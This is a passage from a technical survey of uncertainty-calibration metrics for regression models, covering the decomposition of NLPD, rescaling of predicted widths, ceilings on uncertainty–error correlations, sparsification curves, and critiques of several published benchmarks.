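This answers the objection about the oracle, but errors on different items can still cancel, as they can in ECE. If the majority's share varies between 50% and 100% across items and averages 75%, a model that always picks the majority label with 75% confidence has a true-label ECE near 0. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score and log loss against the label distribution.

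Both sides assume that the model should predict disagreement among raters. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) considers cases where each item has one true label and raters sometimes get it wrong, as in medical annotation. In these cases, a score against the raters' labels reflects both the model's miscalibration and the raters' errors. If a tumour is certainly malignant and 30% of doctors miss it, a model that gives a 70% probability of malignancy matches the doctors' labels exactly but is underconfident.

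## Where calibration error and log density disagree, and how to find the cause

Calibration error and negative log predictive density (NLPD) rank two of the five forecasters in opposite orders. The input-blind forecaster has a mean absolute central gap of 0, against 0.205 for the too-narrow forecaster, but the too-narrow forecaster has the better NLPD, at 2.082 against 2.248. The two metrics respond to different parts of the expected log loss. Algebra separates these parts, and on real data, refitting the width of the predictions helps show which part is responsible for the disagreement.

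### Entropy, information and a calibration penalty

Suppose a forecaster states the density f for some of the inputs, and let q_f be the distribution that the outcomes of those inputs actually follow. For any outcome y,

−log f(y) = −log q_f(y) + log(q_f(y) / f(y)).

The second term averages to KL(q_f‖f). This is a calibration penalty, and it is zero only if the outcomes follow the stated density. The first term averages to the entropy that remains once we know the forecast. That equals the entropy of all outcomes together, H(Y), minus the information that the forecasts carry about the outcome, I(Y; F). Averaging over all the forecasts F gives

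expected NLPD = H(Y) − I(Y; F) + E[KL(q_F‖F)].

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score can be split this way, and named the three terms uncertainty, resolution and reliability. The proof covers targets with finitely many values, but the algebra above also works for densities if all the terms are finite.

| Forecaster | Entropy of outcomes | Information (subtract) | Calibration penalty (add) | NLPD |
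|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.248 | 0.973 | 0 | 1.275 |
| Pooled | 2.248 | 0.786 | 0 | 1.462 |
| Too-wide | 2.248 | 0.973 | 0.318 | 1.593 |
| Too-narrow | 2.248 | 0.973 | 0.807 | 2.082 |
| Input-blind | 2.248 | 0 | 0 | 2.248 |

The too-narrow and too-wide forecasters carry as much information as the ideal one, because anyone who knows the error can correct it by doubling every standard deviation of the too-narrow forecaster or halving every one of the too-wide forecaster. Knowing the mean m provides 0.786 nats of information. Knowing whether an input is easy or hard provides another 0.187 nats, which the pooled forecaster lacks.

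Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, measure missing information against everything the input features could reveal. In their example, an event has a 90% chance for one kind of input and a 10% chance for another, and the two kinds are equally common. A forecaster who always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and has an expected log loss of 0.693 nats. A forecaster who told the two kinds apart and stated 90% or 10% accordingly would have a loss of 0.325, so the missing information adds 0.368 nats to the loss. Recalibration can't remove this extra loss, because it adjusts a stated 50% in the same way for both kinds of input. To reduce it, the model has to use more of the information in the features.

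In this decomposition, more accurate predicted means add information, while incorrect predicted widths add to the penalty. NLPD gives only the total, and Kelen and colleagues object to this mixing of the two.

### Why the rankings reverse

Calibration error does not measure the information term. The input-blind forecaster loses 0.973 nats of information with no increase in calibration error. A forecaster with full information therefore has a better NLPD than the input-blind one as long as its penalty is below 0.973 nats. In the running example, this holds when its standard deviations are between 0.48 and 4.2 times the true values.

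Bröcker shows that when forecasts are miscalibrated, a proper score can rank either of two forecasters first, even if one has all the information the other has. For example, the pooled forecaster has a better NLPD than the too-narrow forecaster, although it has only m and the too-narrow forecaster also has the difficulty of each input.

The metrics can also rank forecasters differently on calibration itself. The confused forecaster, which swaps the standard deviations of easy and hard inputs, has a smaller central gap than the too-narrow one because its overly wide predictions on easy inputs partly offset its overly narrow ones on hard inputs. These errors don't cancel in log loss, so its calibration penalty is 1.778 nats, more than twice the too-narrow forecaster's.

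### Refitting the width

The simplest test for wrong widths is to multiply every standard deviation by the same factor. Levi and colleagues proposed this in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019). The predicted means stay the same, so any change in the metrics comes from the widths alone.

For Gaussian predictions, let z_i = (y_i − μ_i)/σ_i be the error in predicted standard deviations. Multiplying every σ_i by s changes the average loss to

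½ log 2π + mean(log σ_i) + log s + mean(z_i²) / (2s²).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s² = mean(z_i²). The test then has four steps:

1. Compute z_i for every point in a validation set that the model has not trained on, and check that the average of z_i is close to 0.
2. Take s as the square root of the average of z_i².
3. Multiply every standard deviation in the test set by s.
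4. Recompute calibration error and NLPD on the test set.

If the validation and test sets are alike, NLPD falls by (s² − 1)/2 − log s. The reduction is 0.01 nats for s = 1.1, 0.22 for s = 1.5 and 0.81 for s = 2. If the predictive distribution isn't Gaussian, you can stretch its density about its mean and search for the best s numerically.

| Forecaster | Best factor | NLPD before | NLPD after | Central gap before | Central gap after |
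|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1.275 | 1.275 | 0 | 0 |
| Too-narrow | 2 | 2.082 | 1.275 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Too-wide | 0.5 | 1.593 | 1.275 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Pooled, as a mixture | 1 | 1.462 | 1.462 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled, as one Gaussian | 1 | 1.531 | 1.531 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Input-blind | 1 | 2.248 | 2.248 | 0 | 0 |
| Confused | 2.13 | 3.053 | 2.033 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A large fall in NLPD means the widths were wrong. If calibration error also drops to the level expected from sampling noise, most of the problem was probably that the widths were all off by a common factor.

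If NLPD doesn't fall, the cause depends on the remaining calibration error. The input-blind forecaster and the pooled mixture have no calibration error left, so they lack information. The pooled forecaster's single Gaussian has the right variance but the wrong shape, which leaves a gap of 0.07 that no factor can remove.

The confused forecaster shows why both metrics are needed. Scaling lowers its NLPD by 1.02 nats but raises its central gap from 0.10 to 0.15, because its two errors offset each other less when the intervals are wider. Its ENCE falls from 1.33 to 0.62, still far from 0. A high ENCE after scaling suggests that the widths are wrong by different factors on different inputs.

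The test can also settle which of two models is more informative when the metrics disagree, as they do for models A and B from the discussion of NLPD. A has the lower calibration error, but B has the lower NLPD, with smaller errors that it understates. Multiplying B's predicted standard deviations by 1.5 removes its calibration error and lowers its NLPD from 0.43 to 0.21, which shows that B is the more informative model.

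After scaling, the average of z² is 1 on the data used for the fit, so a Gaussian model's NLPD there is 1.419 plus the average log of its rescaled standard deviations. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) describes the z² part of the Gaussian loss as an average-calibration term and the log part as a sharpness term. Of two scaled models, the one whose standard deviations have the smaller geometric mean has the lower NLPD on that data.

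### When the factor misleads

*Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2021) explains that a network learns to match its stated variance to its errors on the training set, but its errors on new inputs are larger. A factor computed on training data would therefore be too small, so validation data are needed. A single factor needs few validation points. With 100 points and Gaussian errors, its standard error is about 7%, and an error of that size raises the negative log predictive density by only about 0.005 nats.

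The validation and test sets should also be independent. *From Pixels to Newtons* (2026) predicts forces in patients' joints from video. It has many related frames for each patient, so it calculates each patient's factors only from the other patients' errors.

More flexible corrections are less useful for diagnosis. Laves and colleagues compared the single factor with a small neural network that adjusts the uncertainties, and the network tended to overfit the validation data. They also point out that a flexible enough correction can always produce calibrated uncertainties, even when the original ones are unrelated to the errors. A low calibration error after such a correction therefore doesn't show that the model's original uncertainties contained any information.

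Bias in the predicted means inflates the factor. If every prediction is too low by one stated standard deviation and the remaining scatter is correct, the average of z² is 2 and the factor is its square root, 1.41. Widening the intervals by that much lowers NLPD by 0.15 nats, but shifting the means would lower it by 0.5. The average of z reveals this bias, so it is worth checking first.

Outliers also distort the factor. Suppose the validation and test sets each have 1,000 points, and the model is calibrated except for one outcome in each that lies 25 standard deviations from its mean. The factor is then 1.27. Applying it lowers NLPD by 0.07 nats but raises the central gap from near 0 to about 0.08, because the intervals for the other 999 points become too wide. Recomputing the factor without the few largest values of z² reveals the distortion.

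Small ensembles need a further correction. If an outcome and the predictions of five ensemble members are all independent draws from the same Gaussian, the average of z² is 2.4 and the factor is 1.55, although the members have exactly the right spread. The excess arises because five predictions give only a noisy estimate of that spread. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) gives a corrected formula for M members,

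s² = −1/M + [(M − 3)/(M − 1)] · mean(z_i²),

which returns 1 in this example and requires at least four members. The uncorrected factor still gives the better NLPD for the five-member ensemble as it stands. The corrected one shows whether the members themselves disagree too little.

### Measuring the information in the widths

A model can have the right average width and still assign its widths to the wrong inputs. One can check for this by comparing its scaled predictions with a baseline that has the same means and one constant standard deviation.

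Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, use a version of this comparison for neural networks that predict the energies of atomic structures and the forces on atoms. Their relative log-likelihood is

100% · (NLPD_model − NLPD_constant) / (NLPD_oracle − NLPD_constant).

The constant baseline sets every predicted standard deviation to the test set's root mean square error, and the oracle sets each one to the size of the actual error. No real forecaster can reach 100%, which Schäfer and colleagues describe as perfect uncertainty quantification. In the running example, the constant baseline scores 1.531, the oracle scores 0.640, and the ideal forecaster reaches only 29%.

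The relative log-likelihood is most informative after scaling. The too-narrow forecaster scores −62% before scaling and 29% after, which shows that its widths were in the right proportions. The confused forecaster still scores −56% after scaling, so one constant width would be better for its users. Schäfer and colleagues scale the widths of each of their models by a single factor, and find factors close to 1 for the models trained to minimize NLPD.

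### Two Bayesian models on Yelp reviews

Some published reversals are much larger than the one in the running example. Wang, Beck and colleagues trained models to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, from 1 to 5, and tested them on 1,500 reviews. Two of the models put layers with random weights on top of the language model BERT, but use different types of layer.

| Model | ECE | NLPD | Mean variance |
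|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, two-layer network with random weights | 0.531 | 3,908.6 | 0.083 |
| BERT, convolutional layers with random weights | 1.513 | 119.2 | 0.089 |
| BERT, linear layer with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.267 | 7.285 | 0.153 |

The two-layer model has about a third of the convolutional model's ECE but 33 times its NLPD. The same reversal appears on ratings of scientific papers and on all three translation-quality datasets.

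Some of the two-layer model's variances must be far below their average of 0.083. If they were all equal to that average, an NLPD of 3,908.6 would require a typical error of about 25 stars, but the scale spans only four. As with the clinical sentence pairs, a single prediction could account for nearly all of the total.

Two of the paper's sentence-similarity examples show why ECE misses this. The two-layer model predicted 1.95 ± 0.0037 for a pair with a true score of 0, and 4.14 ± 0.0056 for a pair with a true score of 4. Both true scores lie far below the predicted 10% quantile, so they count the same in ECE. If the number after ± is a standard deviation, the log losses are about 139,000 and 308 nats. Even the second loss is large because the error, though only 0.14, is 25 predicted standard deviations.

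The convolutional model's ECE of 1.513 is far above 0.60, the score of an unbiased model with zero-width intervals, so its predicted means are probably biased as well. If its intervals have negligible width, about 82% of the true ratings lie on the same side of its predictions. The two-layer model's ECE of 0.531 is below 0.60, so it doesn't indicate bias.

At losses this large, the average of z² is roughly twice the NLPD, so we can estimate the scaling factors from the table as about 90 for the two-layer model and 15 for the convolutional one. Multiplying every standard deviation by 90 would turn a typical value of 0.29 stars into 26. Some of the paper's examples suggest that the variance column lists standard deviations, but even then the result would be about 7 stars. The scaling would bring NLPD down from the thousands but leave the intervals too wide to be useful.

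The two-layer model needs a minimum standard deviation, and the convolutional model first needs its means corrected. Neither model's predicted uncertainty is usable as it is, and the dropout model scores better than either on both metrics.

### A benchmark of thirteen metrics

Wibbeke and colleagues tested how often metrics disagree, using 16 real datasets with 164 to 34,941 samples and 10 noise-free synthetic ones with 1,000 samples each. They trained an ensemble of five small neural networks on each dataset and evaluated each ensemble with 13 metrics.

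For each metric, they ranked the real datasets by model score, from best to worst, then computed the correlations between these rankings. The metrics formed two clusters. One contained NLPD, CRPS, the interval score, the pinball loss for quantiles, root mean square error and sharpness. The other contained the quantile and coverage scores and, more loosely, ENCE. Correlations between the clusters ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. On the synthetic datasets, most of the negative correlations disappeared, except those involving ENCE.

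The researchers then applied four recalibration methods, including the single scaling factor, to the models for the real datasets. They counted a metric as changed if it differed by more than 3%. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse. The proper scores often changed little, while the coverage scores changed more, in both directions. Wibbeke and colleagues warn that authors could choose whichever metric makes their method look successful.

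In the last experiment, they simulated calibrated predictions and damaged them in four ways:

- They multiplied all standard deviations by 0.9.
- They multiplied the standard deviations by factors that varied from 0.9 to 1.1.
- They multiplied all means by 0.9.
- They varied the factors for both means and standard deviations, in opposite directions.

The coverage scores almost always detected the first kind of damage, and the proper scores generally did not. When the means shrank, NLPD was the only proper score that reliably detected the damage, and others showed an improvement. In the fourth test, coverage scores wrongly showed an improvement on about half of the datasets.

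ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) did best overall. CWC is the average interval width divided by the range of the target, with a steep penalty if coverage falls below the stated level. The journal version, Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2026), limits this conclusion to the paper's Gaussian test framework.

### Units, thresholds and planted errors

The clusters partly reflect the units of the targets. Wibbeke and colleagues rescaled the input features of every dataset but mention no rescaling of the targets. Recording a target in centimetres instead of metres multiplies CRPS, sharpness and root mean square error by 100 and adds 4.6 nats to NLPD, all of it in the entropy term. With outcomes in centimetres, the ideal forecaster would have an NLPD of 5.88, which is worse than that of an input-blind forecaster with outcomes in metres. The change of units wouldn't affect coverage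 scores or ENCE.

Metrics that grow with the target's units will therefore rank datasets similarly, regardless of model quality. This would explain why root mean square error, which doesn't use the predicted uncertainty, falls in the same cluster as NLPD. Units can't be the whole explanation, because UCE also depends on them but fell outside both clusters. Two metrics can rank datasets in opposite orders and still rank two models in the same order on each dataset.

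Some of the contradictory results on recalibration are unavoidable. Correcting an overconfident model widens its predicted distributions, so sharpness gets worse whenever the correction works. The smallest dataset also has only about 49 test points. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ENCE of about 0.25 on that many points, so a 3% change in that value means little.

The 3% threshold favours metrics that start near 0. Shrinking correct standard deviations by 10% raises expected NLPD by

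log 0.9 + 1/(2 · 0.81) − ½ = 0.012 nats.

For the ideal forecaster, NLPD rises by 0.012, or 0.9%, and CRPS by only 0.3%, so neither passes the threshold. With 1,000 test points and ten bins, a calibrated model's ENCE roughly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.12. A percentage change in NLPD also depends on the target's units, because changing them adds a constant to NLPD. A paired comparison of the losses on the same 1,000 points would put the 0.012 increase at 2.3 standard errors, enough to detect it.

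CWC passes the threshold for a similar reason. With the penalty setting that Wibbeke and colleagues used, shrinking the standard deviations by 10% lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 92.2% and multiplies CWC by about 4.5. But CWC also doubles abruptly when coverage falls just below 95%, which happens by chance in about half of all samples from a calibrated model. A model whose intervals have zero width also gets a CWC of 0, the best possible score.

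A more basic problem with the planted errors is that outcomes do not follow N(ŷ, σ²) among inputs with the same prediction ŷ. Wibbeke and colleagues drew each prediction from a Gaussian centred on the true value y, so ŷ follows N(y, σ²). The errors have the stated size, and the predictions pass a check of average calibration. But very high predictions tend to be too high and very low ones too low, so pulling predictions toward the average can improve them.

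Multiplying the means by 0.9 pulls them toward zero and changes the expected squared error from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01y². The new error is lower on average whenever the mean of y² is below 19 times the mean of σ². If the range of the target is large, this happens when the root mean square of the targets is below about 30% of their range. Skewed targets with most values near zero, such as the area burned in forest fires, can easily meet this condition, so the improvement in the proper scores may have been real.

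NLPD's success in this test may also be an artefact. For a target with range R, the simulated standard deviation is

σ = 0.05R + sin²(2πy/R) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05R and a tiny positive number replaces any negative result. When R is large, the sine term is negligible and about 16% of the standard deviations end up at that tiny number. A small shift in those means then produces an enormous log loss. When R is 1, the sine term dominates and the typical standard deviation is about half the range. The same formula therefore sets a different test for each choice of units.

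Reversing the simulation would make the size of each planted error, in nats, known in advance. One can keep a model's predictions and draw each outcome from N(ŷ, σ²), which makes the stated distribution the true one for every input. Any change to the means or widths then worsens the expected value of every strictly proper score. Multiplying all the standard deviations by 0.9 raises the expected negative log predictive density by 0.012 nats, while drawing the factor uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1 raises it by about 0.003 nats, an increase too small to matter in most applications.

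## Reading correlation scores beside calibration metrics

Papers that report calibration error and NLPD often print correlations in the same table. Three kinds are in use:

- The accuracy correlation compares predicted means with true values.
- The uncertainty–error correlation compares predicted standard deviations with absolute errors.
- The spread correlation compares predicted standard deviations with the standard deviations of people's ratings, for items that several people have rated.

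Correlation scores use either Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. Neither changes if we multiply one variable by a positive constant or add a constant to it. We therefore can't tell from a correlation whether all the standard deviations are too small by the same factor, or whether all the means are too high by the same amount.

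### Correlations for the five forecasters

The table adds the confused forecaster, which swaps the standard deviations of easy and hard inputs.

| Forecaster | Accuracy correlation | Uncertainty–error correlation | Mean absolute central gap | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.873 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.275 |
| Pooled | 0.873 | undefined | 0 | 1.462 |
| Too-wide | 0.873 | 0.51 | 0.205 | 1.593 |
| Too-narrow | 0.873 | 0.51 | 0.205 | 2.082 |
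| Input-blind | undefined | undefined | 0 | 2.248 |
| Confused | 0.873 | −0.51 | 0.10 | 3.053 |

Every forecaster that predicts m as its mean has an accuracy correlation of 2/√5.25, or 0.873, regardless of the uncertainty it predicts. The input-blind forecaster always predicts the same mean, so computing its correlation would require dividing by zero.

The uncertainty–error correlation is the same for the ideal, too-narrow and too-wide forecasters, because their standard deviations differ only by a constant factor. It is undefined for the pooled forecaster, whose standard deviation is constant. A negative correlation identifies the confused forecaster.

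### The ceiling on the uncertainty–error correlation

The ideal forecaster's 0.51 looks mediocre, but no forecaster could do better on these inputs. *σ* varies from input to input, with mean *s* and standard deviation *cs*. Each error is σε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of σ. Let *a* be the mean of |ε|. If the model states σ correctly,

Cov(σ, σ|ε|) = a · Var(σ) = ac²s²,

Var(σ|ε|) = E[σ²] − a²s² = (1 + c² − a²)s².

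Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

r = ac / √(c² + 1 − a²).

For Gaussian errors, a is 0.798, so

r = 0.798c / √(c² + 0.363).

| c, the relative variation of the true spreads | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of a perfect model | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.68 | close to 0.80 |

This is a ceiling because the best prediction of an error's size from the input is its expected value, aσ. A value of 0.13 may therefore come from a perfect model on a test set where all the inputs are about equally difficult. Errors with heavier tails lower the ceiling. At c = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.45 for a Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom and 0.41 for a Laplace distribution.

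*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) explains that large errors should come only from predictions with large uncertainties, but small errors can come from any prediction, since an uncertain prediction is sometimes right by luck. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, 1,000 errors come from exactly the stated Gaussians, yet the rank correlation is only 0.49. The formula gives a Pearson correlation of 0.52.

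### Correlation with human spread

The same formula gives a ceiling for the spread correlation. With few raters, the standard deviation of an item's ratings is a noisy estimate of the true spread of opinion. If the ratings are Gaussian, the estimate equals σ times a random factor, and *a* is now the mean of that factor, which is 0.798 for two raters, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for fifteen.

| Raters per item | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
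|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread correlation of a perfect model, c = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Two raters provide no more information about spread than a single error does, so the two ceilings are the same. Corpora with many raters per item, such as USTS, allow a more demanding comparison. For categorical ratings, the entropy correlation serves the same purpose and depends on the number of raters in the same way.

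A model can do well on one of these correlations and badly on the other. If a sentence comes from an unfamiliar domain but its meaning is plain, the model should be uncertain even though the raters agree. The model's large standard deviation would then help the uncertainty–error correlation and hurt the spread correlation. Zerva and colleagues trained one of their models on annotator disagreement, but they report how its predicted spread compares with errors, not with that disagreement.

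### Simulated reference values

Without a reference value, readers interpret the same correlation differently. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from chemistry. One group obtained rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 and called its uncertainties a useful proxy for error, while another obtained 0.52 and warned against relying on the ranking.

Rasmussen and colleagues propose simulating a reference value for the rank correlation, the same way one finds a perfect model's calibration error on a finite test set. They draw errors from the model's own Gaussians about 1,000 times and average the resulting rank correlations. This average is the value the model should get if its stated uncertainties are right.

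Nine random forests, trained on sets of 100 to 150,000 molecules, predicted how readily each of 5,000 test molecules dissolves in oil rather than water. The standard deviation of the individual trees' predictions served as the uncertainty. The observed correlations were between 0.10 and 0.14, while the simulated references were between 0.18 and 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The low references show that the predicted uncertainties varied little, by roughly 16% of their mean if the Gaussian formula holds.

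All nine models still scored lower than their uncertainties implied, because errors on easy and hard molecules differed less than predicted. The two models with the least training data generally underestimated their errors. In the other seven, the larger uncertainties were too large and the smaller ones too small, but these opposite miscalibrations nearly cancelled, so the mean absolute central gap was at most 0.01.

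A correlation score can also exceed its reference value. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a neural network on 150,000 molecules and estimated the uncertainty for each test molecule from its average distance to the ten nearest training molecules. They measured the distance either in the network's last layer or in an earlier vector that represents the molecule.

| Source of the uncertainty | Observed rank correlation | Simulated reference | NLPD |
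|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.17 | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| Molecule vector | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Molecule vector, refitted | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.48 |

The molecule vector's first set of uncertainties had too narrow a range. A more flexible conversion from distance to variance widened the range and raised the reference correlation to the observed value. The observed correlation didn't change, because the order of the uncertainties stayed the same. All three rows use the same predictions, so only the uncertainties differ. Even so, the molecule vector has the better correlation, while the last layer has the better NLPD.

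The choice of test set can greatly change a correlation score. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a model on a noisy cubic curve with inputs between −4 and 4. On test inputs from the same range, the rank correlation between errors and stated uncertainties was 0.05, and the reference value was 0.27. When they extended the test range to −6 to 6, the same model scored 0.65, which matched the new reference value. A third of the test inputs now lay outside the training range, where both the errors and the stated uncertainties were much larger.

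### What a matching reference establishes

The simulation needs an assumption about the shape of the errors. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, tested how much this matters on nine published datasets, most of which had clearly non-Gaussian errors. With Gaussian errors, the references ran from 0.11 to 0.57, while the observed rank correlations ran from −0.03 to 0.62. Two models of the stability of perovskites, a family of crystals, had the same observed value:

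| Model | Observed rank correlation | Gaussian reference | Mean z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Gaussian process | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The correlation score and the mean z², the average squared error in units of the predicted variance, reveal a different fault in each model. The ridge regression's correlation matches its reference, but its mean z² is above the ideal value of 1 because its predicted standard deviations are about 10% too small, which a correlation can't show. The Gaussian process's uncertainties have the right average width but rank the errors less well than they should.

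Pernot concludes that comparing the correlation across datasets makes little sense, which follows from the ceiling, and that if the error shape is unknown, one can only check that the correlation is positive. The latter seems too cautious for these data. Replacing the Gaussian with a t-distribution with six degrees of freedom lowered the reference values by only 0.01 to 0.02 and didn't change the conclusion for any dataset, though Pernot attributes that agreement to chance. A reasonable compromise is to simulate with both shapes and draw a conclusion only if the results agree.

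The expected NLPD can be calculated without such a simulation, although Rasmussen and colleagues ran one. Pernot points out that for given Gaussian predictions, it follows directly from requiring a mean z² of 1. It equals 1.419 plus the average log standard deviation.

### Sparsification curves

A sparsification curve, also called a confidence curve, shows how well the uncertainties rank the errors. One removes predictions step by step, starting with those with the largest predicted uncertainties, and plots the mean absolute error (MAE) of the rest. If the uncertainties are informative, the curve falls.

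The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) compares this curve with an "oracle" that removes the largest actual errors first. Let MAE_U(α) be the mean absolute error after removing the share α with the largest uncertainties, and MAE_O(α) the same after removing the share with the largest errors. Then

AUSE = ∫₀¹ [MAE_U(α) − MAE_O(α)] / MAE(0) dα,

where MAE(0) is the error on the full test set. Lower values are better, but 0 is out of reach for most models, because it requires knowing the size of every error in advance. In the running example, the ideal, too-narrow and too-wide forecasters all score 0.29, and the confused forecaster scores 0.99.

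Constant uncertainties make the order random, so the pooled forecaster's expected score is 0.64. The input-blind forecaster gets a better score, 0.57, although it uses less information. AUSE compares each model with an oracle built from that model's own errors, so the scores of models with different errors are not strictly comparable.

Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, therefore replaces the oracle with a curve simulated from errors drawn according to the stated uncertainties, and uses the root mean square error instead of the MAE. Because the stated uncertainties set the root mean square of the simulated errors, the average reference curve doesn't depend on the shape of the assumed distribution.

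This reference also makes the curve sensitive to calibration. In one set of random-forest predictions, the uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2. The summed distance between the curve and its reference was 9.5, whereas a calibrated model would stay below 1.1 in 95% of simulations. Dividing every uncertainty by √2 reduced the distance to 0.77, below the new 95% limit of 0.83. Rescaling can't change AUSE, because it preserves the order of the uncertainties.

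The curve needs no bins, which helps it reveal small anomalies. For the Gaussian process in the table above, the curve dropped abruptly to 0 near the end because a cluster of predictions had errors below 10⁻⁸ but stated uncertainties of about 0.01. A check with 20 bins had shown nothing unusual at that level of uncertainty.

### A doubtful case against rank correlation

In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues advise against Spearman's correlation for evaluating uncertainty and recommend AUSE instead. They generated four synthetic datasets:

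- one with constant noise;
- one whose noise varied with the input;
- one whose outcomes fell at random on either of two curves;
- one with a gap in the training inputs.

On each dataset they trained an ensemble of five networks and an energy-based model, which can represent distributions of almost any shape. They scored both models and the true distribution. No rank correlation exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, even for the true distribution.

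The reported correlation of 0.028 can't be right for the data with varying noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4·|cos(1.5πx)|, with x between −1 and 1. If the inputs are evenly spread, the coefficient of variation of that standard deviation, c, is 0.48, and the true distribution should have a Pearson correlation of 0.50 and a rank correlation close to that. With 1,000 test points, sampling error is only about 0.03, which is too small to explain the difference.

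Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues noticed that the correlation shrank towards 0 as the test set grew. They explain that many inputs near x = 0 have similar uncertainties but very different errors, and that this matters less when points are sparse. These inputs keep the correlation below 1, but the ceiling of 0.50 already includes their effect, so a larger test set should bring the estimate closer to 0.50, not to 0.

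Their AUSE values are also inconsistent with the correlations. The true distribution's AUSE on the varying-noise data is 0.23, whereas ordering the points at random would give about 0.67. The inconsistency is even clearer in the data with two curves. The ensemble predicts the midpoint between the curves, with a spread roughly equal to the distance to either one, so its stated uncertainty almost equals its error. Its AUSE of 0.007 is nearly perfect, which requires a rank correlation close to 1, but the reported correlation is −0.042.

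A programming error is the most likely explanation. For example, many sorting functions return the positions of the sorted items instead of their ranks, and correlating two lists of positions gives values near 0 on large test sets. Whatever the cause, these results are no reason to avoid Spearman's correlation. It has no fixed target value, but neither does AUSE, which for the true distribution was 0.59 with constant noise and 0.23 with varying noise.

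The two-curve data show that a high correlation score can accompany a badly wrong predicted distribution. The ensemble ranked its errors almost perfectly, but its NLPD was 0.81, against −0.79 for the true distribution. It placed its highest density midway between the curves, where hardly any outcomes fell.

### Ranking items for review

Some uses of uncertainty require only a ranking of the predictions. Suppose a team can check half of the predictions in the running example and picks those with the largest standard deviations. It would find 99% of the errors above 1.5, although the correlation is only 0.51. The too-narrow and too-wide forecasters would work as well as the ideal one for this purpose. With the pooled forecaster, the team would have to pick at random and would find half of these errors.

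Uncertainty estimates can be useful even when their correlation with error is very low. The random forest trained on 150,000 molecules had a rank correlation of 0.14, but its typical error was nearly twice as large for the most uncertain predictions as for the least uncertain.

Pernot compares two published models of reaction rates that ranked their uncertainties identically. One model's 95% intervals were up to eight times too wide, while the other's were at most twice too wide. Their confidence curves were the same, and Pernot considers both suitable for active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next. Uncertainties can also pass a calibration check and still be useless for finding mistakes. For 257 predicted heats of formation, the average interval width was roughly right, but removing the most uncertain predictions didn't lower the error of the rest.

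Calibration is necessary when a decision depends on the size of the uncertainty. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a model that ranked errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41, but greatly overstated its largest uncertainties. They warn that active learning would sample those molecules too often. Their warning applies to methods that weigh the uncertainty against the predicted value or sample in proportion to it. A method that only picks the most uncertain molecules would make the same choices after any rescaling of the uncertainties.

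The same distinction appears in translation review. In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) tried to find the worst 2% of about 5,000 English–German translations. They ranked the translations by the probability that their quality was below a threshold q, which is Φ((q − μ)/σ) for a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As more translations were selected, this ranking found more of the worst ones than ranking by predicted quality alone.

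Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same factor doesn't change how the translations rank by risk, so a team that only has time to review the 100 riskiest doesn't need calibrated probabilities. A team that reviews every translation with a risk of 10% or more does need them, because if the predicted standard deviations are half the true ones, a true risk of 10% appears as 0.5% and the translation goes unchecked.

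### Correlations in machine translation evaluation

Glushkova and colleagues called the accuracy correlation the "predictive Pearson score" and the uncertainty–error correlation the "uncertainty Pearson score". They reported both alongside NLPD, ECE and sharpness, citing earlier evidence that NLPD and ECE may not be enough to evaluate uncertainty.

The size of an error doesn't reveal its direction, so their remark that a model with a very high uncertainty–error correlation would be able to correct its own predictions is not quite right. In the two-curve example, the ensemble estimated the size of its error almost exactly, but its uncertainty didn't indicate whether the outcome would be above or below its prediction.

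Their uncertainty–error correlations for nine language pairs ranged from 0.015 to 0.477. The correlations rose when experts annotated the translations. For Chinese–English with Monte Carlo dropout, the correlation rose from 0.109 with the original ratings to 0.309 with expert annotations. Better annotations may have raised the ceiling, because rating noise that affects all translations equally makes their total spreads more alike, which lowers c.

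A clearly positive correlation between predicted uncertainty and error didn't guarantee a good NLPD. In one test, the model predicted how much editing English–Latvian translations needed. Monte Carlo dropout had a correlation of 0.376 and an ECE of 0.020. The baseline, which gave every translation the same variance, had a worse ECE (0.108) but a better NLPD (1.017 against 1.209). Glushkova and colleagues had adjusted the dropout variances to minimize calibration error, which doesn't necessarily minimize NLPD.

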